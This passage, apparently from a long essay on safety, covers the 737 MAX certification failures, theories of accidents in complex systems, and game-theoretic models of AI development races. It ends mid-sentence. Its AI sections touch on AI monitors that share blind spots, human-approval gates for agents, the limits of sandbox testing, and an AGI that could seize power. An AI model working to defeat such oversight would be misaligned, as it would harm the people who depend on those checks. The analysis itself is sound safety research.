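In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, while FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. But Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee that he first heard of the result while preparing for his interview in 2020. When he approved the stronger MCAS in 2016, he also did not know that the system relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

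Some of those engineers had asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. After a test flight that month, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the aircraft badly out of balance, which is broadly what happened in both crashes.

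Several people who knew parts of this were authorised representatives, Boeing employees who check the company's work on the FAA's behalf. The committee found that at least four of them knew of the ten-second test, and found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated both to Boeing in the last months before certifying the aircraft in March 2017.

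FAA offices also failed to share information with each other. On the morning of 30 March 2016, two Boeing executives approved the stronger MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot had heard about it. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected their test flights, but they did not tell the office that decided on pilot training. The office that supervised Boeing's delegated work learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

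Whether the FAA "knew" about the stronger MCAS therefore depends on which office one means. Boeing says it told regulators about the change many times, which may be true. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned it, but Boeing had not updated the certification plans that would have alerted the right people to it. None of the 88 papers written for the certification on particular features of the aircraft was specifically about MCAS.

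FAA experts did object to another part of the MAX's design, but their managers overruled them. The experts thought that fragments from a bursting engine could cut the cable controlling the rudder. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, advised that the design did not comply with the rules. The cable played no part in the crashes, so we cannot say that heeding this advice would have saved the 346 people who died. An earlier case, involving Boeing's 787, is stronger evidence. An FAA engineer had proposed enclosing the plane's lithium batteries in steel, but FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who chose not to use an enclosure. In January 2013 batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel enclosure.

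#### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air MAX flying to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what was wrong and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. After landing, the captain reported the warning messages but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died.

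On 7 November, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, but FAA staff had deleted a mention of MCAS from the draft. On 3 December the agency completed an estimate that, if nobody fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The House committee puts that life at 30 years, and Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at about 45, so the forecast amounts to a crash every two or three years.

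The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the agency expected by July 2019. That decision looks less reckless if one considers only those months. A forecast of 15.4 crashes in 30 years for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft works out to one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years or so. If an average of 400 MAXs had flown for the eight months until the fix, they would have flown about 270 aircraft-years, with a roughly 3% chance of another crash. If the 15.4 crashes were spread over 45 years instead of 30, the chance would be nearer 2%.

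But at that rate, the Lion Air crash would have been very unlikely. Boeing had delivered about 240 MAXs in the 17 months before it, which gives perhaps 170 aircraft-years of service and a less than 2% chance of a crash in that time. Lion Air might have been very unlucky, and the directive might have made later crews safer. It was also quite possible that the FAA's estimate was much too low. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports the estimate's key assumption, that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. Boeing's test pilot had needed longer, but Boeing seems never to have told the FAA. If only 90 crews in 100 had responded correctly in time, the 3% estimate would have been about 25%.

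On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA said in a statement to Fox Business that it completed a further risk analysis on 12 March (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*). It grounded the MAX the next day, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Aerospace America reported that the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision not to ground the aircraft in December by saying the agency had believed its directive was enough. He also told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash, but later acknowledged in a written answer that it had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The House committee never found out which senior leaders had seen the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's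 staff in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details.

The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes a later review by the National Academies of Sciences, which made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the reviewers, although that estimate had prompted the review.

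#### Which dangers people saw

Someone at Boeing had seen almost every danger MCAS posed. The main possible exception is how pilots would be affected when a single bad sensor set off several alarms at once, which Boeing did not test in a simulator before certification. But engineers had worried about faulty sensors, so the company could have investigated this too.

Most of the case fits a discounted danger. Boeing had a test result, several pointed questions and a safer design on its own tanker, but it kept assuming that pilots would react in time. The committee repeatedly calls this gambling. That seems too strong for Teal, who did not know the facts that would have made his approval a gamble. The word may be fairer for some of the people who kept MCAS out of the manuals, but the committee says it is hard to know whether they meant to deceive or judged badly.

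The FAA came closest to knowingly accepting a danger in December 2018. Its staff had estimated in writing how many crashes to expect, and the agency chose to accept the risk temporarily rather than ground the fleet. The estimate was probably far too low, so the FAA was also discounting part of the danger. Boeing knowingly accepted a smaller risk when it delivered about 200 aircraft with a broken alert that was meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It found the fault in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

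Competition from Airbus explains why Boeing reused an old airframe and hurried, but it did not make the crashes inevitable. Boeing could have connected MCAS to the aircraft's existing second sensor and still competed with the A320neo. It began making that change after the crashes.

### Whether organisations can repair this

Organisations can try to prevent these failures by giving a safety office the power to stop a project, requiring managers to answer dissent in writing, and promising not to punish people who report mistakes. Boeing and the FAA already had something like the first two measures, but these did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes.

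The authorised representatives were supposed to be independent of Boeing's commercial interests, but Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's own safety staff, 49% of respondents thought that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason why colleagues kept quiet. These surveys don't measure how often people stayed silent, but a safety office is much less useful if many of its staff are afraid to report problems.

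The engineers who objected to the rudder cable had a formal procedure for dissent, and it worked up to the last step. An oversight board convened a panel of experts, which agreed with the engineers, and the board backed the panel. The responsible manager then replied that the deciding authority had considered the recommendations and that everyone had followed the rules, but did not address the engineers' objection. A stricter rule would require the manager to say which technical claim was wrong and why.

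Such a rule need not give every engineer a veto. Dissenters are sometimes mistaken, and the ones we read about in inquiries are those who turned out to be right. Nobody seems to have counted how many overruled objections at the FAA or Boeing were wrong, and without that count, it is hard to know how much weight a typical objection deserves.

#### What aviation learned from near misses

No-fault reporting has a better record, and it began after one airline's knowledge of a danger failed to reach another. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

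The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral party. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes names before sharing a report. The FAA generally does not fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

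Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in about two million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes if they trust the recipient. The number of lives this has saved is harder to establish. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but airlines also adopted better ground-warning equipment, simulators and training in cockpit teamwork, and nobody ran a trial to compare safety with and without the reports.

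The number of reports is not a good measure either. When the management researcher Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units in the 1990s, she found more recorded drug errors in the better-led teams, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them. A laboratory that set its managers a target of fewer incident reports might get fewer reports without having fewer incidents.

NASA's system also has no power over what happens after a report is filed. In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, an American airline captain used it to complain that the aircraft's flight manual was inadequate. The complaint went into the database, and the MAX kept flying. A confidential report would have been more useful the month before, if the Lion Air captain had thought to mention the two switches and somebody had passed the message on overnight. NASA's system works more slowly than that,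 and is better suited to finding patterns across many flights than to stopping the next flight.

AI companies also need to connect scattered signs, as the signals OpenAI missed around its July 2026 incident suggest. A laboratory could fairly easily copy the promise not to punish people who report their own mistakes, but NASA's independence would be harder to copy. Someone other than the laboratory would have to pay the people who read the reports, and those readers would still need a way to reach whoever can stop a release before it happens.

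## Whether good management can prevent accidents in complex systems

A better reporting system can get a warning to someone who can act on it. People who study accidents have argued for decades about whether such improvements are enough to prevent them. The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow thought some systems would have serious accidents however well people ran them. Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that had run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents, and thought good organisation was a large part of the reason.

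### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow's theory in *Normal Accidents* concerns two properties of a system. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time for anyone to step in. Perrow treats a university as complex but loosely coupled, because its parts interact in many ways but someone can fill in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but much simpler. Nuclear power plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow thought they would inevitably have accidents. He called these "normal accidents" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

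Every large plant has stuck valves and blown fuses, and engineers expect them. The trouble comes when such failures combine. A system with 1,000 parts has about 166 million combinations of three parts, far too many to examine. If each combination had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 15% per year. Most combinations in a real plant are harmless, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows why Perrow didn't think better valves would solve the problem.

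He also thought that the two properties placed conflicting demands on managers. The people closest to a fault in a complex system need freedom to improvise, because written instructions can't cover situations that nobody foresaw. But if the system is also tightly coupled, improvising in one place can quickly cause damage in another, so somebody at the centre needs to be in control.

#### Three Mile Island

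Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It began when a minor fault in the water-cleaning equipment cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. Backup pumps started within seconds, but somebody had left valves closed on both of their pipes, so no water got through. Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

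Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the valve should then have closed but stuck open, while the operators' instruments indicated that it had closed. About 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of the total, escaped in the first 100 minutes.

The plant's emergency pumps could have replaced this water. But the operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. The stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser, and water rose towards it even as the reactor was losing water. The operators thought the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

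The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and that the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. It agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause.

Three Mile Island is an imperfect example of what Perrow calls a normal accident. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains that people should not be able to recognise any warning of a normal accident beforehand, because each fault looks like an ordinary, minor problem. But more than a year before the accident, an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had analysed how the pressuriser level could rise while the pressure fell. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that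 his analysis reached the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC, but that nobody notified the other utilities. The faults combined faster than the operators could understand them, but with a timely warning the operators might have recognised what was happening.

### What the Berkeley researchers found

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began to study what they called high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, developed many of the same ideas. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations that the three researchers watched at sea on US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier seems an unlikely place to find reliability, because many of the crew are about 20 years old and almost all of them leave within 40 months or so.

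An aircraft lands on a carrier by using its hook to catch one of four cables, each attached to an engine that the crew set by hand for the aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can pull the hook off, and one that is too light can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the four engines, crew members repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen people around the ship listen in. Experienced listeners pay little attention to routine messages but react almost at once to anything that sounds wrong.

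In April 1987 the carrier Enterprise recorded its 250,000th landing of this kind, which had required about a million separate settings. It had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew thought there had been six or seven serious errors in the whole fleet over 20 years, and Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at about one in a million.

This is impressive, but it covers only one type of mistake, and a fire on the same ship in 1969 killed 28 people. The estimate also depends on people's memories, because the Navy does not record wrong settings that somebody corrects in time. That is surprising for an organisation that is a standard example of learning from near misses.

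The carriers also had a partial answer to the conflict Perrow described between central control and local freedom. The Navy has a strict hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking person on the flight deck must stop operations if they see a danger, without first asking a superior. The Navy doesn't punish people who stop operations by mistake, and it often publicly praises those who were right. At other times, officers from different units settle the next day's flying mostly by arguing about it, and the person who knows most about a problem often has more influence than the most senior one.

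All of this takes constant practice. Rochlin and colleagues compare the ship to "one gigantic school", in which nearly everyone is teaching one job while learning another. They followed one carrier whose training period the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult mid-ocean exercise, and the risks were visibly higher.

The group also studied air traffic controllers, who stay much further from danger. They keep aircraft five miles apart, which leaves time to correct most mistakes. Their staff turnover is low and their equipment rarely changes. Perrow accepted that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. The two sides therefore agree that people can sometimes redesign work to make it safer.

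Midwest Reliability Organization's *The Five Principles of High Reliability Organizations* (2022) introduces the version of these findings that Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later wrote for managers. They recommend looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations, staying close to daily operations, preparing to recover from mistakes, and letting the people with the most expertise decide. These seem like good habits. But the Berkeley group picked organisations that were already succeeding and didn't compare them with similar ones that failed, so we can't tell how much the habits contributed to their success.

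Stanford University Press' *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies covered units that did not necessarily represent the larger organisations they belonged to. A flight deck can be extremely reliable while the navy that runs it makes poor decisions about what ships to build. Similarly, an AI company might have an excellent security team and a board that approves a dangerous model.

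### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, using declassified records on American nuclear weapons. The high-reliability theory should have done well in this test because the military could afford backup systems, its crews trained constantly, and no leader wanted an accidental nuclear explosion.

One of the incidents took place on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The Air Force had dispersed fighter aircraft armed with nuclear missiles to bases across the northern United States. Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could’ve Blown Up the World* (2021) retells the incident from Sagan's research and an interview with him. Around midnight, a guard at the base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and reportedly shot at it. He raised the sabotage alarm, which also alerted other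 bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the alarm for a Soviet attack instead.

The intruder was a bear, but the pilots at Volk Field believed that a war had begun and were starting their engines. A commander telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop the aircraft.

The extra alarm was meant to make the base safer, but it nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air. In *Limits of safety*, a summary of his research, Sagan writes that adding safety devices to a complex organisation often creates hidden ways for several of them to fail together. He also blames tight coupling, and the self-interest that keeps organisations from learning from their accidents. During the same crisis, the Air Force had an Atlas missile ready for a test launch at Vandenberg in California, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations,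 Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). The Air Force went ahead with the test even after putting nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, so the Soviet Union could have mistaken the launch for an attack.

#### What the near misses prove

Sagan found many more dangerous incidents than one would expect from a highly reliable organisation, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. On this view, the United States avoided disaster partly through luck and the good sense of a few individuals. A defender of the Berkeley group could answer that this good sense was part of the system. At Volk Field, someone close to the problem doubted the alarm, checked it and stopped the operation, much as a sailor on a flight deck should.

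Not every incident came close to disaster. Sagan told Racket that the bear incident was still "many steps" from all-out nuclear war. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that several safeguards would have to fail before a weapon exploded or launched by accident, and that only one or two failed in most of the known incidents. But it also found that such failures were routine, which leaves fewer working safeguards in a crisis.

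The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the standard used earlier for the shuttle's 24 successful flights, 81 years without one rule out only risks above about 3.6% a year. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), makes a similar point by comparing people who rely on the record since 1945 to a turkey that can't foresee Thanksgiving from being fed every day.

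Perrow's theory has its own weakness because it is compatible with almost any safety record. A supporter can say that an accident was inevitable if it has happened and is still to come if it hasn't. People also disagree about which accidents fit the theory. Rochlin and colleagues list Bhopal and Chernobyl among those that meet Perrow's criteria, but Downer reports that Perrow himself excluded both. Sagan's evidence is enough to reject the idea that training, money and backups can make a dangerous system almost perfectly safe, but it doesn't show that a serious accident was bound to happen.

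### Accidents caused by reasonable beliefs

Downer thinks both sides overlook a third kind of accident. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant fell to her death and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Metal straps divided the skin into ten-inch panels, so that a tear would turn at the nearest strap and open a small flap, letting the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing tested it by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. Boeing also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for an aircraft's lifetime, and found no major cracks.

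The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, whereas Aloha's aircraft was 19 years old, had spent its life in warm, salty air, and had badly glued joints that let in water. Tiny cracks grew around a row of rivets and then suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. Engineers had believed cracks would grow slowly enough for routine inspections to find them.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, an accident caused by a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold. As with Castle Bravo, no reporting system can pass on a warning that nobody knows how to recognise. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative technologies. They are also likely to happen again until someone finds the mistake, whereas the exact series of faults at Three Mile Island might never recur. But engineers can learn much more from an epistemic accident, because they can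 use it to correct their beliefs about the technology.

Aloha 243 is not a perfect example either. Engineers already knew that some early 737s had faulty joints that encouraged cracking, and the official investigation criticised the airline's maintenance. Aloha replied that it had met all the regulator's requirements. Downer argues convincingly that the engineers had good reason to trust the straps. It is less clear that nobody could have found the cracks, though he argues that inspectors would not have understood their significance.

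### How airliners became reliable

Modern airliners are surprisingly safe, given how much tests can miss. American regulators require each safety-critical system in an airliner to average more than a billion flight-hours between failures. Downer (2017) notes in *The Aviation Paradox* that testing a single system for that long would take over 114,000 years. Engineers therefore add backups and estimate the risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of the parts. If two parts each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But failures may not be independent, since a flock of birds that stops one engine may well stop the other.

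Downer argues that regulators can predict how a new airliner will perform because most of its design comes from earlier ones. Long service reveals rare faults that no test would find. Investigators study every crash, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years. And manufacturers change their designs so slowly that the lessons still apply to the next aircraft. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting either in airliners.

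Concorde, the supersonic airliner, did not have these advantages. Its wings, alloys and cruising altitude were unusual, and only 14 aircraft entered service. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, which Downer takes as evidence that it was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is limited evidence, but an aircraft with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing on each flight would have only about a 5% chance of crashing in 50,000 flights, so Downer is probably right.

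Many people die while the industry learns this way. The head of the FAA told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process". The learning also needs continual effort. Boeing relied on the 737's long record when it built the MAX, but the software that caused the crashes had no such record. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer finds it ominous that such a simple, preventable error could endanger an airliner.

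### How frontier laboratories compare

Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and airlines benefit from several conditions that good management can't easily create. Frontier laboratories have these conditions for much of their everyday work, but mostly lack them for decisions that could be catastrophic.

| Condition | In reliable organisations | In frontier laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Airliner designs change over decades | New models arrive within months and can do new things |
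| Many repeated operations | One carrier made 250,000 landings | Models handle vast numbers of requests, but each company trains few frontier models |
| Fast feedback | An aircraft catches the cable or misses it | Obvious faults appear quickly, but hidden ones may not appear in tests |
| Spare resources | Controllers leave five miles between aircraft | Money is plentiful, but time is short when rivals are close |
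| Survivable errors | After a crash, the industry can learn and continue | Most errors are survivable, but a catastrophic step is not |

These are judgements about the nature of the work. A study of how laboratory staff handle mistakes day to day, like the Berkeley group's study of carriers, would be better evidence.

Aircraft carriers show that technology need not be completely stable for an organisation to manage it well. After 1946 the US Navy moved from propeller aircraft to jets and from straight decks to angled ones, and its crews learned most of the new procedures at sea. But when the Soviet Union was preparing its first large carrier, Rochlin and colleagues expected its crew to need several training periods of two or three years each, and to lose lives unless they were remarkably lucky. A navy can survive such losses while it learns, but a catastrophic step would leave no chance to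 learn this way.

Backups are also harder to arrange for AI than they appear, because AI systems with similar training may have the same blind spots. A laboratory can cheaply add a second system to monitor the first and a third to monitor the second, but one error could get past all three, just as one flock of birds can disable both engines of a plane.

Laboratories can do more about coupling. They can make an agent wait for a person's approval, limit what it can reach, or give it new powers over months instead of all at once. These measures give people time to notice a fault before it spreads. They also make the agent slower and less useful, so a company under production pressure will be tempted to remove them.

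Some researchers in the field doubt that reliability is always a sensible standard. Schulman (2021) argues that high-reliability organisations can manage some uncertainty well, but that a case like the COVID-19 pandemic may involve too much uncertainty for the standard to apply. A company training a model with unfamiliar abilities may be in a similar position, because it can't reliably avoid failures it doesn't yet know how to define.

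#### Whether cheap trials make up for this

Unlike Boeing, AI developers can test weaker models first, run thousands of trials at little cost, and shut down a model that misbehaves. They can also test an exact copy of a model, with the same weights, whereas Boeing's test fuselage differed from Aloha's aircraft in age and construction. These advantages strengthen Rohin Shah's argument that developers would learn from small failures before large ones were possible.

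Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, answers that this works only if the tests resemble the conditions the system will face in use. Byrnes, a safety researcher, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a spacecraft that would fly through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the sensor for heat and radiation, but it had to work the first time it got there. Byrnes thinks the same will be true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Its developers can test it in a sandbox, but not in a world where millions of copies are inventing new technologies and could seize power.

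Byrnes compares gradual testing to exploding a bomb at a tenth of its planned strength, then at a fifth, to find out whether the full-strength bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Success in the smaller tests would be weak evidence about the full-strength one. The comparison is slightly unfair, because small explosions could have helped physicists check the quantities in their calculation. Trials on weaker models could also be very informative if researchers understood how behaviour changes as models improve. His main complaint is that they don't yet understand this.

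One reader replied that engineers could still make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack. Byrnes agreed that this was better than nothing, but compared it to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track. You can't predict from that figure how the car will handle at high speed in cold rain.

#### Yudkowsky's standard

Byrnes also thinks that AI companies mostly lack the ability, culture, time and even desire to do this kind of engineering. For support he cites Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which dates from November 2017 and so can't tell us how laboratories operate now. It is more useful as a demanding standard. Yudkowsky lists six things that a project would need, and describes what would be adequate for each:

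- *Trustworthy command*: every board member understands the danger, and the board would accept technical leaders having a way to erase the AI if the board suddenly tried to publish it.
- *Research closure*: everyone agrees to keep dangerous discoveries secret, and people learn only what they need for their work.
- *Security*: even a major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort.
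- *Commitment to the common good*: the leaders put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of doing everything that seems like a good idea to them.
- *Alignment mindset*: a person with deep understanding of how an AI could go wrong leads the technical work, with almost unlimited influence over the organisation.
- *Resources*: the project is about two years ahead of everyone else.

Some of these requirements are hard to assess. Yudkowsky wrote that an adequate alignment mindset would essentially require trusting himself or Nate Soares, though he did not rule out a project led by Paul Christiano. An outsider who doubts his judgement has no independent way to apply that test. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes that a project's own staff have missed.

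The requirement for a two-year lead is much easier to check. No laboratory meets it, as the close contest between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 showed. Yudkowsky wanted the lead because he expected that a project able to build a dangerous AI would need at least another year before it could build a safe one. At most one laboratory can be two years ahead of all the others, so better management could not make every laboratory meet this requirement.

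## How a race makes informed developers take risks

Competition can lead even a well-run company to cause a catastrophe that it sees coming and does not want, which undermines the argument that a capable organisation would stop in time. Two rivals may both understand and fear a danger, yet each may decide that going fast is better than letting the other win. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built many models of such races. Their conclusions differ on whether openness and safety research make a race less dangerous, mostly because they make different assumptions about how bad it is to lose, how much luck matters and what rivals can see.

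### Two companies and a choice of speed

Suppose two companies are each developing a powerful AI system, and each can be careful or go fast. The risk of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 20% if one goes fast and 30% if both do. A company that goes fast against a careful rival wins 90% of the time, and if both make the same choice, the odds are even. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets k, which lies between 0 and 1. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

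A company's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average value of winning or losing. If both companies are careful, it is 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5k).

| | k = 0 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.475 | 0.808 | 0.903 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.792 |
| Careful against a fast rival | 0.080 | 0.584 | 0.728 |
| Both fast | 0.350 | 0.595 | 0.665 |

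When k is 0, the companies think losing is as bad as a disaster. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, getting 0.72 instead of 0.475 against a careful rival and 0.35 instead of 0.08 against a fast one. So both go fast and get 0.35 each, although if both were careful they would get 0.475 each and face one-sixth the risk of disaster. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in this example it holds for any k below about 0.62.

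When k is 0.7, each company does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to be careful. A company should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 26% chance that its rival will be. At k = 0.65, it would need to be about 72% sure. When k is above about 0.73, a company does better by being careful even if its rival goes fast.

In one compelled step, a head of research telephoned two rivals and offered to wait if they would. A call like this can solve the problem if the companies only lack trust in each other, because none of them gains by breaking its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking its word, so they would need an enforceable agreement.

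We cannot tell from public statements which situation the laboratories are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as favouring a pause if every competitor paused too. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also favour that, since each gets 0.475 if all pause and 0.35 if all race. It is harder to know whether a company would keep to a pause that it could secretly break.

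#### What losing is worth

The value of k depends on how far apart winning, losing and disaster are. In this example, care is always best if the drop from losing to disaster is at least 2.7 times as large as the drop from winning to losing. Someone who thinks of disaster as human extinction, and of losing as a competitor getting rich, should therefore put k close to 1. Rohin Shah expects developers to be careful for the same reason.

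But k can be much lower for people who fear what the winner would do. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Vladimir Putin's 2017 statement that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". A government that believes an enemy would gain that much power by winning may think losing is nearly as bad as a disaster.

The rivals need not agree about k. Suppose one company puts it at 0 and the other at 0.7. The first goes fast whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, goes fast too. The risk of disaster is then 30%, even though the second company would have been willing to be careful if its rival had also put k at 0.7.

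Misjudging the danger can also start a race. Suppose both companies put k at 0.8, so they would be careful if they knew the true risks, but both believe every risk is half its real size. Going fast then seems better to each company, whatever its rival does. Both go fast, thinking the risk of disaster is 15% when it is 30%. Each could honestly say that competition left it no choice, but neither would have raced if it had judged the danger correctly.

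Several authors reject the view that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom. This seems sensible, because a small change in k can turn one kind of game into the other. None of these arguments requires companies to be unselfish. But showing that a race is against everyone's interests does not prevent it if the people in charge estimate the risks or rewards differently.

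### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety cancels out one unit of capability. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

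Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. So 1 − e corresponds to k in the two-company example. The race depends more on skill when μ is larger, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety.

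Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses:

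s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

When three teams compete with μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is two thirds. Adding teams raises that chance because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be without being overtaken. Suppose the leader is Δ points ahead and chooses safety level s. The second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and would then avoid disaster and get a payoff of 1 with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s, where e is the level of enmity. The two options are equally good for the second team when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team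 a reason to overtake. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

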